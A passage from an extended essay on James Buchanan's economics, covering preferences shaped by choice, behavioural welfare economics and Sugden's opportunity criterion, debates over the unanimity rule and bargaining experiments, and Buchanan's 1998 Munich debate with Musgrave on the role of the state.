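Buchanan developed the idea that people often make choices to change what they will want later in his 1979 essay "Natural and Artifactual Man". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) gives the examples of losing weight, finishing college and becoming a better spouse. Buchanan's own examples included education and learning to appreciate music. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming*, he wrote that someone who acquires knowledge is "investing in becoming a different person", with a different utility function.

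Suppose Ben pays 100 for a music course that raises the value he places on a concert from 5 to 40. He then goes to ten concerts at 20 each. By his old tastes, he loses 15 on each concert plus the cost of the course, or 250 in all. By his new tastes, he gains 20 on each concert and ends up 100 ahead after paying for the course. An economist recording the effect on Ben's utility has to choose between these figures. Buchanan would add that Ben could not fully foresee his new tastes when he paid for the course.

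This is a serious problem for anyone who measures welfare by preferences. Fumagalli (2022) reports in *Preferences versus opportunities* that most welfare economists still treat satisfied preferences as a major part or sign of welfare. But some philosophers and economists identify welfare with pleasure, or with goods such as health. If they are right, there are facts about Ben's welfare whether or not he has chosen anything, and a planner might still have something to add up even if Buchanan was right about preferences.

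### Can a choice be wrong?

In "The Foundations for Normative Individualism" (1991), Buchanan criticised the usual economic defence of free choice, which is that people are the best judges of their own good. If a person's good exists apart from his choices, we can ask whether he or an expert is better at identifying it, and sometimes the expert will be. Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Slavery* (2017) recounts his example of defenders of slavery from Plato to the nineteenth century, who argued that less capable people were better off under the rule of more capable ones. Buchanan wanted an answer to this argument that would hold even if people did differ in capability.

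Buchanan argued that no criterion of well-being exists by which a choice could be "correct" or "incorrect". Each choice also changes the chooser a little, so the person who looks back on it is not quite the person who made it. Sugden quotes him as writing, "All there is are individual choices".

The view that no choice can be bad for the chooser goes too far. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) gives the example of Norma, who has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers what is in them and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the apples. Norma would surely call her choice a mistake, and it is implausible that she became a different person between picking up the box and opening it. Buchanan made exceptions for people with severe mental illness, but it is hard to explain why they need protection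 if no choice can be bad for the chooser.

Buchanan did not need such a strong claim to defend liberty. We can think that Ann is about to do something foolish and still believe that the decision is hers. The claim would also not be enough by itself. If there were no facts about what is good for slaves, slave owners could no longer say that slavery benefited the slaves, but it would not follow that the owners had to free anyone. To reach that conclusion, we need Buchanan's moral premise that individuals are sovereign.

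The claim also weakens his case for agreement. Buchanan had said that neighbours who agree to drain a swamp all gain in their own judgement. If no choice can be better or worse for the person who makes it, their agreement is not evidence that they gained. Consent can still matter as an exercise of each person's authority over his own life, which is how Rizzo interprets Buchanan.

### When the question changes the answer

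Psychologists have found many cases in which people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant to their welfare. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these people, 72 per cent chose the first. Another 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, and only 22 per cent of this group chose the first.

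Defaults also affect what people choose. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate, while 82 per cent of those who were donors by default stayed donors, although switching took only a click.

Timing has a similar effect. In experiments that Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein published in 1995, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew nearer.

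Rizzo describes another case, in which one bet offers an 80 per cent chance of $10 and the other an 8 per cent chance of $100, so each pays $8 on average. People tend to put a higher price on the long shot but choose the safer bet when offered both. If Cal does this, an economist who goes by his prices will conclude that he prefers the long shot, and one who goes by his choice will conclude the opposite.

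Sugden thinks the evidence that defaults and wording affect people's choices supports Buchanan's complaint that economists wrongly assume preferences exist before people choose. But Buchanan might not have welcomed this support, because psychologists can often predict these effects, and he associated real choice with unpredictability.

The findings also make choices a poorer guide to what is good for people. If Ann is an organ donor only because that is the default, her being a donor reveals little about what she values. Votes may have the same problem. An economist might win unanimous support for a health plan by describing the lives it would save, and lose it by describing the deaths it would fail to prevent. Buchanan could reply that voters have the authority to decide either way. But he also wanted the vote to test the hypothesis that everyone prefers the plan to the status quo, and it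 cannot do that reliably if the result depends on the wording.

The evidence suggests that people have firm preferences between some options and no settled preference between others. Cal, for example, is likely to prefer an income of 160 to one of 60 however the choice is worded. People's utility functions would then have gaps, but they would still rank some options.

### Preferences without the mistakes

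Behavioural welfare economists try to fill these gaps by working out what people would choose if they made no errors. The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler imagine a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. Something has to go at the front, so Sunstein and Thaler recommend that the director arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", while leaving every dish available. They define this standard as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

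Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach for assuming that each inconsistent person has a consistent inner chooser. Suppose Cal takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. Position explains the choice, and Cal may have no underlying preference between the two.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, turns the point into a dilemma. If people actually hold the hidden preferences, every inconsistent choice goes against their better judgement, which is implausible. If the hidden preferences are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. For example, Thoma might lose her desire to read and learn if she had all the information in the world, but that does not make reading pointless for her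 today. She suggests starting from a person's present concerns and correcting only the reasoning that leads from them to a choice.

She thinks a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel can do this. They first discard choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding, like Norma's choice of the yellow box. They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins 2018) discusses Sunstein's example of Mary, who is happy with a cheap Bronze health plan if that is her default but would be equally happy with a more comprehensive plan if that were the default. If neither choice is a mistake, the method does not rank the two plans. It could still rank both above having no insurance, if Mary never goes without insurance when either is on offer. A social welfare function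 built on such rankings would be incomplete but still meaningful.

It can be hard to say what counts as a mistake. Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi asked people to value pairs of investments that paid the same sum on the same date. They described one by its final payout and the other by its rate of return. For instance, 100 invested at 6 per cent a year grows to about 201 in twelve years, so "201 in twelve years" and "6 per cent for twelve years" describe the same investment. When people who misunderstood compound interest valued the two differently, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. That is a good objection if someone understands both descriptions and still values them differently.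 But someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect only 172, and so is wrong about how much the investment pays.

Sunstein replies to such objections that many errors are so obvious and costly that correcting them should not wait for a theory of error. He supports fuel-economy rules for cars, for example, because he thinks buyers give too little attention to running costs even when a label states them. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves agree that they do this. If they don't, an economist cannot justify the rules to them as a correction they would welcome.

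### Opportunities in place of preferences

Sugden would rather judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that having more options is in each person's interest, whether or not their preferences are consistent. He compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. You don't know whether at eighty you will want a world cruise or a home for stray dogs, but you can already see that a larger pension is better.

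Sugden's criterion for markets concerns what groups of people can achieve by trading with one another. It requires, roughly, that whenever a group could rearrange its members' goods, either the members can make that rearrangement at market prices or at least one of them can get something plainly better at those prices. He proves that a competitive equilibrium meets this criterion. The proof does not assume that anyone has stable preferences, so it supports Buchanan's view of the market as a network of voluntary exchanges without relying on his theory of utility.

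More opportunity for a group can mean less for one of its members. If two towns remove a barrier to trade, people can make exchanges that were impossible before, but a local cheesemaker may be able to afford less once cheaper cheese arrives from the other town. Sugden accepts this, arguing that everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range can grow or shrink as others use theirs.

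### Liberty for people who don't want to change

Buchanan concluded in 1979 that a person wants "liberty to become the man he wants to become". Sugden thinks this fits poorly with contractarianism, because contractarians must offer reasons that each citizen can accept. Buchanan's argument gives no reason for valuing liberty to someone who expects to go on drinking coffee and has no plans to improve himself. When Sugden went to university at eighteen, he wanted new experiences and a good career, and did not think of himself as changing his preferences. A planner might conclude that people who make no effort at self-improvement lose nothing when the government restricts their choices.

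Sugden does not suggest that Buchanan wanted this. He prefers another of Buchanan's ideas, summed up in the motto "Don't tread on me" from a flag of the American War of Independence. People can demand liberty simply because they want it, without having to explain what they will do with it.

The criticism is fair, but the motto will not appeal to everyone either. In his last decade, Buchanan lamented what he called "parentalism", which the Fraser Institute describes as a desire to be relieved of responsibility for one's own choices. People with this desire may not want more options, and a contractarian has to convince them too.

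### Replies to Sugden

Fumagalli argues that opportunities are no easier to measure than preferences. A menu of coffee and Coke clearly offers more than coffee alone, but it is unclear whether it offers more than a menu of tea, milk and water, or whether three nearly identical colas should count as three options. Answering such questions usually requires some information about what people want. Most policies raise the same difficulty. The transfer, for example, gives Cal more options and Ann fewer. A rule that ranks one set of options above another only when the first contains all of the second and more therefore cannot be used to judge whether the transfer is an improvement.

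Fumagalli also doubts that more options are always better. Some people avoid keeping cigarettes or alcohol in the house because they don't trust their future choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both prisoners would do better if neither had the option to confess. Sugden's criterion is therefore open to a version of his own objection to Buchanan, since people who want fewer options will not accept that having more is in their interest. Fumagalli defends using corrected preferences instead, but admits that economists cannot reconstruct them without making value judgements about welfare.

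Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, draw on Buchanan's account of choice to argue that, besides opportunity, people need the ability to find their way among their options, especially when one person's choices shape another's preferences. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, likewise call Sugden's criterion insufficient, though a step in the right direction.

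One of Dold and Rizzo's examples is a hypermarket that opens in a small German town, which gives the residents more options but may also change their tastes. Sugden admits that his book did not consider how such changes might spread from the customers to their neighbours, and that it was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people recognise their own self-control problems. He adds that the residents might well vote to keep their traditional shops and then do their own shopping at the hypermarket. He does not think either preference is more authoritative. Buchanan's principle that there are only individual choices does not help decide between them, since the residents would have chosen both.

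## Whether unanimous consent is a workable and fair standard

Buchanan judged a policy by whether everyone affected agrees to it. If anyone refuses, the existing arrangement continues, whoever it favours. Critics say that this protects injustice and lets a single holdout demand concessions from everyone else. They also ask how the test can cover people who have no vote, such as children, and how anyone can know what people would accept if nobody asks them.

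### The option that needs no votes

In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry imagined five people sharing a railway carriage that has no sign about smoking. Some want to smoke and others object. If they need unanimous consent to change the default, a single smoker can block a ban where smoking is allowed, and a single objector can keep a ban in place where it isn't. The rule favours whichever side benefits from the default, and doesn't help the passengers choose one. Amartya Sen remarked in 1970 that under such a rule Marie Antoinette's opposition would have saved the French monarchy. The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) went further and called consensual decision "logically unattainable", because people remain exposed to one another's power whichever rule they adopt.

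Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, distinguish two complaints about the unanimity rule. One is that it treats the options unequally, since a change needs every vote and the status quo needs only one. The other is that it treats people unequally, since those who like things as they are can impose their wishes on everyone else. Any requirement above a simple majority does this to some degree. For example, when five people vote under a two-thirds rule, two opponents can block a change that three want, but two supporters cannot pass a change that three oppose.

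In 1914, Virginia's legislature faced a choice like the one in Barry's carriage. Red cedar trees can carry cedar rust, a fungus that is harmless to them but attacks the leaves and fruit of apple trees. The legislature let the state entomologist condemn and destroy cedars within two miles of an orchard, without compensating their owners. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1928 and observed that doing nothing would have been "no less a choice", because the orchards would then have suffered. Petach's *Whose State and Whose Economy?* recounts how the economist Warren Samuels and Buchanan argued over the case in the early 1970s. Samuels held that the government had to favour one group or the other, and that neither action nor inaction would have won everyone's consent.

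Buchanan replied that the apple growers and the cedar owners might have struck a bargain. If the rust cost the growers 500 and the cedars were worth 100 to their owners, the growers could have paid the owners 300 to cut the trees down, and both sides would have gained. If there were too many growers to organise this, the legislature could have arranged the compensation. Buchanan also allowed that both groups might earlier have accepted majority rule, knowing that it would sometimes hurt them. In that case, he thought, the judges should have asked only whether the legislature had followed the constitution.

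So the test gives some guidance, but the bargain is based on the assumption that the cedar owners were entitled to infect the orchards. If the growers had been entitled to healthy trees, the owners would have had to pay at least 500 to keep cedars worth 100 to them, so they would have cut the cedars down without compensation. The cedars are cut down in both cases. The groups disagree only about who should bear the cost, and either way of assigning it leaves one group worse off than the alternative would. Samuels concluded that Buchanan's approach defends the existing structure of power, whatever it is.

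### Reform as renegotiation

Buchanan's fullest answer is in *The Limits of Liberty*, which begins with two people who live without law, each stealing from the other and guarding against theft. Suppose that, net of this effort, A ends up with ten units of goods and B with two. If they agree to disarm, each saves the equivalent of five units, so A has fifteen and B seven. Years later, A comes to think that B has grown stronger and that a return to fighting would leave them with six each. Buchanan suggests that A may then accept a new division of thirteen to nine to keep the peace.

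Buchanan generalised this into a way of assessing any set of rules. People compare their present position with what they could expect if everybody renegotiated the rules from scratch. If the two are close, they mostly obey. If they are far apart, the government has to spend more and more on enforcement, and those who do well under the rules have a selfish reason to offer better terms.

Buchanan also gave an example with a rich man, whose asset yields $100,000 a year, and a poor man, who earns $5,000. The government takes half the rich man's income and spends it so badly that the rich man gets benefits worth $10,000 and the poor man $20,000. Their real incomes are therefore $60,000 and $25,000. The rich man offers the poor man a third of his asset if he will agree to abolish the government's budget. The rich man would then have $66,667 and the poor man $38,333, so both would gain.

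The poor man can bargain because he has a vote, which is as much a part of the status quo as the rich man's asset. This is a good reply to critics who think Buchanan simply wanted to protect existing property from taxation. But the two men's gains, $6,667 and $13,333, add up to the $20,000 the government had been wasting. If it had wasted nothing, neither man could have gained income except at the other's expense. Buchanan added that a rich man who feared heavier taxes or a revolution might agree even without gaining income.

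All this helps disadvantaged people only if they can make trouble. If A had grown stronger instead, so that a fight would leave A with eleven units and B with one, the same reasoning would support a move from fifteen and seven to something like sixteen and six. Buchanan recognised that people who control the government may feel secure enough to refuse any concession, and he expected that to end in disorder or revolution. He also applied his model to slavery. If the strong can seize nearly everything the weak produce, the weak may agree to work for them in return for slightly more than they could otherwise keep. He called this a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" and included it to make his theory fully general. The example illustrates that an agreement may be worth little when one side starts from a desperate position.

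Unanimity would also give slave owners a veto over abolition. Peter Boettke, writing for Liberty Fund, accepts that when the status quo favours one group, a reformer of Buchanan's kind must follow the principle of compensation "to its logical conclusion". Britain did something like this in 1833, when Parliament voted £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the slaves. Compensating owners has some merit as a way to end slavery without a war, but it was the slaves who were owed compensation. Buchanan's premise that each individual is sovereign condemns slavery outright, yet his procedure lets owners demand payment before they agree to end it.

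Viktor Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, argues that both sides of this debate conflate different issues. One can accept that every reform has to start from the status quo without believing that the status quo deserves protection. Buchanan denied that he was defending it, and said that almost anyone would privately prefer something else. But a rule that lets any beneficiary block reform protects the status quo, whether or not the rule's advocates like it. In *The Reason of Rules*, Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan made a more modest case for caution, arguing that rules help people predict one another's behaviour and that each change destroys some of that information. This justifies making rules hard to change, but not giving everyone a veto.

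Munger and Vanberg defend Buchanan by asking critics for a "measuring stick", a way to judge whether the status quo is legitimate that doesn't depend on agreement. Buchanan doubted that one exists. But if he was right, the status quo has no better claim to legitimacy than the alternatives, because people never agreed to it either. Cal can ask who is entitled to impose the present rules on him, just as Buchanan asked who is entitled to impose a change on Ann.

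Munger and Vanberg also mention a milder reading, on which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not necessary to make a change legitimate. This reading is much easier to defend, and it means Buchanan need not object to abolishing slavery against the owners' wishes. But it also leaves him without an argument against the transfer from Ann to Cal, since Ann's refusal would no longer be enough to make the transfer illegitimate.

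### The price of one vote

The duck shooter would lose 300 if his neighbours drained the swamp. They expect to gain 1,000 in total after paying for the work, so he can demand 999 and still leave them slightly better off. If each neighbour bargains as hard as he does, they will not reach a deal and the swamp will not be drained.

Even without greed, unanimity is hard to reach in a large group. If each of 100 people independently has a 95 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6 per cent. Under Wicksell's rule of seven eighths, the proposal would almost always pass. Buchanan therefore accepted less demanding rules for ordinary decisions, provided everyone agrees on the constitution that contains them.

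If unanimity is required only for the constitution, a single holdout can still block agreement there. Under the Articles of Confederation, the United States could amend its basic rules only if all thirteen states agreed, and in 1782 Rhode Island rejected an import duty that the other states had approved. The 1787 Constitution avoided a repeat by taking effect once nine states had ratified it, though only among the states that ratified.

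Buchanan and Tullock expected fewer holdouts at this level because people who don't know how a rule will affect them have no special interest to bargain for. But in *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan dropped that assumption to study people who know they are unequal. So his answer to the holdout problem requires people to be uncertain about who will gain, while his account of renegotiation assumes that A and B can judge their own strength with some confidence. He could reply that uncertainty comes in degrees. In his Nobel lecture, which Munger and Vanberg quote, he said that people choosing a rule that will last for many years are behind a partial "veil of uncertainty".

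### Bargaining over £20

Requiring more votes makes it harder to pass a given proposal. Buchanan and Tullock also predicted that people would bargain harder if they had a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this prediction at Oxford. Groups of three students had £20 to divide. In each round, a randomly chosen student proposed a division and all three voted. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 per cent and they tried again. Two sessions of twelve students used majority rule and two used unanimity.

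Standard theory predicts no delay under either rule. After a failed proposal, £18 is left, and each student can expect a third of it on average. An offer of £6, or a penny more, should therefore win a vote. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so the division should be £14, £6 and nothing. Under unanimity, he needs both, so it should be £8, £6 and £6.

The students did not behave like this. Miller and Vanberg found that individuals were more likely to reject offers under unanimity, which caused more costly delay. To see why both effects matter, suppose each of the other two students accepts an offer with a probability of 0.8. It then passes 96 per cent of the time under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. If having a veto also makes each of them tougher, so that the probability falls to 0.6, the success rate under unanimity drops to 36 per cent. (These probabilities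 are invented.)

People might still want unanimity because, in the experiment, it produced more equal divisions and everyone received something. Someone with an equal chance of getting each of the predicted shares, and whose utility is the square root of the money, would value the gamble under majority rule the same as £4.26 for certain, and the gamble under unanimity the same as £6.63. They would prefer unanimity even if they knew it would waste four rounds. If they cared only about the average amount, any extra delay would make them prefer majority rule.

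Later experiments mostly confirm that unanimity is slow. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups. The extra delay was no greater in large groups, contrary to their expectation, but proposals failed more often in large groups under both rules. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players talked for longer before proposals under unanimity, although every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before a proposal was made.

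A veto is also worth more to people who lose less if there is no deal. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, analysed a game in which negotiations may break down and leave each player with a fixed fallback payment. Under unanimity, a player with a better fallback always gets more in equilibrium. This links the holdout problem to the status quo, because Ann, who lives well without a deal, can hold out for better terms than Cal can.

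Unanimity does better than majority rule when there is a good reason to wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* discusses a theoretical result that majorities can agree too early. Suppose three people can divide 90 now or 120 next year. Two of them can take 45 each today. If they wait, neither knows who will be in next year's majority, so each expects only 40 on average. They take the money now, and the group loses 30. Under unanimity, each person would hold out for at least 40, and 90 is not enough to give all three that much, so they would wait.

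### Majority rule with a veto

Some people refuse consent because they doubt a plan will work, not as a bargaining tactic. Suppose three officials each have private evidence about a reform that is right 70 per cent of the time. If they vote as their evidence suggests, a good reform passes 78 per cent of the time under majority rule but only 34 per cent of the time under unanimity. An official who realises that his doubts would block the reform may vote yes against his own evidence, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. However, majority rule can pass a reform that benefits two officials and ruins the third.

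In *Get Rid of Unanimity* (2018), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe propose majority rule with a veto. A reform passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it, so members can vote against it without blocking it. Those who merely have doubts vote no, and those who know that the reform would harm them use the veto. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, they called a rule of this kind "unanimity with constructive abstention" and recommended it for its simplicity. Their *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) found that the veto rule did better than unanimity, as the theory predicted, and that a model of strategic voting described participants' behaviour fairly well.

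Buchanan could adopt this rule without giving up anything important, since nobody would have to accept a reform that they are sure will hurt them. But the rule does not deal with the duck shooter, who can threaten a veto as easily as a no vote and ask for the same 999.

### People who never signed

Many people who live under a constitution were born after others agreed to it. Buchanan acknowledged that sons may feel no duty to keep their fathers' promises. In an illustration in *The Limits of Liberty*, 0.001 per cent of the founders' behaviour breaks the agreed rules, rising to 0.01 per cent in the next generation. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. Buchanan advised judging the existing rules as if people were making them by contract now.

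This brings in heirs once they are old enough to break the law or bargain over it. It does nothing for people who are still too young, or not yet born, when others make a decision that affects them. Suppose the ten households by the swamp can borrow 3,000 for a scheme that will keep the mosquitoes away for twenty years. The scheme is worth 2,000 to them, and whoever lives there in forty years will have to repay the loan. All ten vote yes because each gains 200 and pays nothing, so the scheme passes the unanimity test even though it costs more than it is worth.

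Buchanan argued in 1958 that government borrowing passes costs on to future taxpayers, and he later campaigned for a constitutional rule requiring balanced budgets. But future taxpayers cannot vote for that rule, and present voters who care only about themselves have reason to oppose it. A social welfare function can take future taxpayers into account, provided that the person specifying it includes them.

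Munger and Vanberg note that the ability to leave would help, because people who can easily move elsewhere have less to fear from any voting rule. But a child cannot move out of the village, and the later residents arrive after the loan has been taken out.

### Agreement that nobody gives

Nobody has held a unanimous vote on the constitution of a large country, so Buchanan often wrote about what people might "conceptually" agree to. In *The Limits of Liberty*, he asked whether existing institutions could conceptually have emerged from a contract, and limited his proposed constitutional revolution to changes that everyone might conceptually accept.

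If unanimous consent requires only that people in some situation could have accepted an institution, the test is too easy to pass, since Buchanan's own model allows for a contract of slavery. To make it stricter, the theorist has to specify what the parties know, what they want and what happens if they refuse. Rawls did this and derived principles of justice from his description. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

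Buchanan had a similar complaint about Rawls. He praised the idea that just principles are those that people would agree on under fair conditions, but regretted that Rawls went on to predict which principles they would choose. Buchanan refused to say what the limits of liberty should be. Viktor Vanberg's *J. M. Buchanan's contractarian constitutionalism* (2020) defends this kind of advice as conditional, like an engineer's. The economist tells citizens how to solve a problem if they want to solve it, and he is wrong if his solution fails.

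However, a claim about what everyone would accept at an imaginary convention can't be tested the way an engineer's bridge can. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan refrained from saying what people would agree to, and as a result the book gives little help in choosing between constitutions. He was less restrained in *The Calculus of Consent*, where he and Tullock argued that rational people would accept less than unanimity for ordinary decisions. They were predicting the result of a hypothetical choice, much as Rawls did.

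### Does uncertainty bring back the sum?

The chooser in *The Calculus of Consent* expects to be on different sides of future votes more or less at random. If he thinks he is equally likely to occupy any position in society and maximises his expected utility, he ranks rules by the average utility they produce, as a utilitarian would. This is Harsanyi's argument for maximising the sum of utilities, applied to the chooser in Buchanan's own theory.

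The transfer could never pass Buchanan's 1959 test, but it can pass unanimously at the constitutional stage. If Ann, Ben and Cal do not yet know who will have which income, and a logarithmic utility function describes their attitude to risk, all three will vote for a rule that provides the transfer, as a kind of insurance.

According to Miller and Vanberg, Guttman also argued in 1998 that a chooser who had an equal chance of being in every position, and who didn't dislike risk, would want every project whose gains exceed its losses, including those that a small minority would block under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg reply that the winners from such a project could always compensate the losers, so some version of it could pass unanimously. Their reply holds for the swamp if bargaining is easy, but not for the transfer, which loses too much money for anyone to compensate Ann.

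Buchanan could resist the argument by denying that the chances are equal. People who adopt a constitution usually know something about their talents and their families' wealth. If Ann thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of being the rich one and a 10 per cent chance of being in each of the other two positions, the transfer lowers her expected log utility by about 0.04, and she votes no. If she thinks her chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the transfer raises her expected log utility by about 0.06, and she votes yes. As long as the other two chances are equal, she votes no once her chance of being rich exceeds about 69 per cent. The transfer can therefore win unanimous consent even if people are only fairly uncertain about their prospects, but some people know more than that.

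Buchanan could also deny that there is a single sum to maximise. His chooser keeps his own tastes, including his attitude to risk, unlike the one in Harsanyi's mature version. If Ben cares only about his average income, he will oppose the transfer, while a more cautious Cal will support it, so they will still have to bargain over the constitution.

A more drastic reply is that there are no utilities to average, because people have none until they choose. This would block the utilitarian conclusion, but it would also damage the argument of *The Calculus of Consent*, in which a person chooses a voting rule by estimating the costs he can expect from future votes. Buchanan can hardly allow that estimate but rule out estimating what it would be like to be poor.

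The remaining disagreement is about authority. A utilitarian thinks the transfer is right because it raises the sum of utility, and that people behind a veil would choose it for that reason. Buchanan thinks the rule would bind people because they had actually chosen it, when they could have chosen something else. This difference matters if people have actually voted. If the vote is hypothetical, the people who must pay have not consented under either account, and Buchanan can no longer claim that his rests on consent.

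### Choosing principles behind a veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer studied such choices in the laboratory and reported the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five students discussed how to distribute income before they knew their own incomes. They could maximise the lowest income, as in Rawls's difference principle, or maximise the average. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or while limiting the gap between the richest and poorest. If a group agreed unanimously on a principle, that principle determined what its members could earn, and each member then drew an income class at random.

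More than three quarters of the groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls expected. The result supports Buchanan, because it shows that strangers who don't know their future positions can reach unanimous agreement. It doesn't refute Harsanyi, who thought people would maximise average utility. Someone who fears poverty may come close to that by accepting a slightly lower average income in return for a safe minimum.

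These groups chose from a short list that the researchers had prepared, and they were playing for modest sums. A student who lost the draw received less money but did not face a life of poverty. People who adopt a constitution have to write their own list of options, and many of them can guess how well off they will be.

The bargaining experiments are better evidence, but on a narrower point. They can isolate the effect of a voting rule by giving similar people the same money to divide, and they show that a veto makes people harder to satisfy. But in Miller and Vanberg's game, a majority could leave the third student with nothing but could not take money he already had. The experiment therefore measured the cost of delay but excluded the kind of loss that unanimity is supposed to prevent. It also gave everyone the same chance to make proposals and the same fallback. How much delay people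 should accept in return for protection from a majority depends on how much that majority could take from them, and no experiment with £20 can establish that.

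## Whether governments can act on a social welfare function

How much protection people need from a majority depends partly on how governments behave, which economists often leave out when they recommend a policy. Sugden explains that they address their advice to a single imagined planner or policy-maker, who must have both the desire and the power to maximise welfare. Buchanan called this person a benevolent despot and credited the criticism to Wicksell.

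In his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986), Buchanan recalled finding Wicksell's book just after finishing his doctorate. He said it gave him "a tremendous surge of self-confidence", because a famous economist had already challenged the orthodox theory of public finance. In a passage that appears in UBS's *Who was James Buchanan?*, he said he then called on his colleagues to "postulate some model of the state, of politics" before they analysed policies.

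If Ann, Ben and Cal decide by majority vote and each considers only his or her own income, they vote two to one to build the road, although it lowers the sum of logs by 0.38. An economist who wants the government to have the power to build roads because good roads raise welfare should also count the bad roads it will build.

### Self-interest and authority

Buchanan argues that officials have interests of their own, and that even selfless officials would lack the authority to impose one ranking of policies on everybody else.

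Ingemar Ståhl, who presented the prize, focused on self-interest in his *Award ceremony speech*. He found it hard to believe that people who look after themselves in the market become "economic eunuchs" when they enter politics. He mentioned well-organised producers who gain at the expense of scattered consumers. Suppose a tariff brings ten firms 100 each and costs 1,000 consumers 1.50 each. Consumers lose 500 more than the firms gain, but each firm has a reason to lobby for the tariff, and hardly any consumer would give up an afternoon to save 1.50.

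In a part of the Nobel lecture that Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, Buchanan assumed only that people put some positive value on their own income or position. He did not think officials cared only about money, and he added, in words quoted in *The Nobel Prize* (2008), that his assumption did not mean "imputing evil or malicious motives to political actors". Suppose a minister cares about the sum of logs but would also like the donation that Ann will make if the road goes ahead. If the donation matters to him as much as a rise of 0.1 in the sum, he rejects the road, but if it matters as much as a rise of 0.5, he makes the wrong decision and builds it, even though he may care a good deal about the public.

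Buchanan raised the question of authority in his *Banquet speech* (1986). He said Wicksell had seen a contradiction in treating individuals as the ultimate sources of value while judging the economy or the state by "non-individualistic standards". A sum of utilities counts only the welfare of individuals, so his objection must be that those individuals did not choose it as their standard. A selfless official who knew everyone's utility would approve the transfer, but Ann could still ask who gave the official the right to do so.

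### The Munich debate

*Musgrave and Buchanan On the Role of the State* (Oates, 2000) reviews the published proceedings of a week-long debate between Buchanan and Richard Musgrave in Munich in March 1998. Neither man thought of the state as a being with a life of its own. Musgrave called it "an association of individuals engaged in a cooperative venture", a description Buchanan could also have given.

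Musgrave thought the public sector was as legitimate as the market and dealt with different problems. He believed governments should supply public goods, redistribute income fairly, and keep employment high and prices reasonably stable. He admitted that they wasted money and made mistakes, but he wanted rules "not only to restrain, but to enable". In his view, governments grew in the twentieth century mainly because voters wanted a safety net, protection from economic ups and downs, and a fairer share of growth.

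Buchanan thought governments grew because majority coalitions use taxes on everyone to pay for benefits to themselves. According to the Cato Institute's *Public Finance and Public Choice*, he argued that public goods might account for spending of about 10 per cent of national income, far too little to explain the growth. This doesn't refute Musgrave, who thought voters also wanted governments to redistribute. The same review recounts that Buchanan, comparing government to a pet tiger, once asked Musgrave whether he would muzzle it in case it bit someone. Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass.

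Buchanan said, with apologies for oversimplifying, that Musgrave gave more weight to the good that collective action can do, while he himself gave more to the harm it can do when unrestrained. Evidence could in principle narrow that difference. But Buchanan also said his whole approach came from wanting to prevent "the exploitation of man by man" through politics, and a favourable record of government spending would not remove that concern.

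His remedy was a principle of generality, under which politicians could pass only measures that benefit everyone more or less equally. For taxes, he favoured a single rate and an equal grant to each person, the scheme used earlier to illustrate the optimal tax formula. If the rate is 20 per cent and nobody works less, Ann, Ben and Cal pay 200, 80 and 20, and each gets 100 back. Their incomes become 900, 420 and 180. Cal ends up better off than under the transfer, without politicians singling anyone out.

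Musgrave strongly opposed the idea. He thought it would cost too much. In this example, the government has to collect 300 to take a net 100 from Ann. He also objected that it was hardly progressive among people with high incomes. Someone with 10,000 would pay a net 19 per cent, and someone with 100,000 would pay 19.9 per cent. The scheme also doesn't fully restrain majorities. Ben and Cal have below-average incomes, so they would gain from a higher rate and could outvote Ann to get it, unless a constitution fixed the rate.

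### When officials fall short

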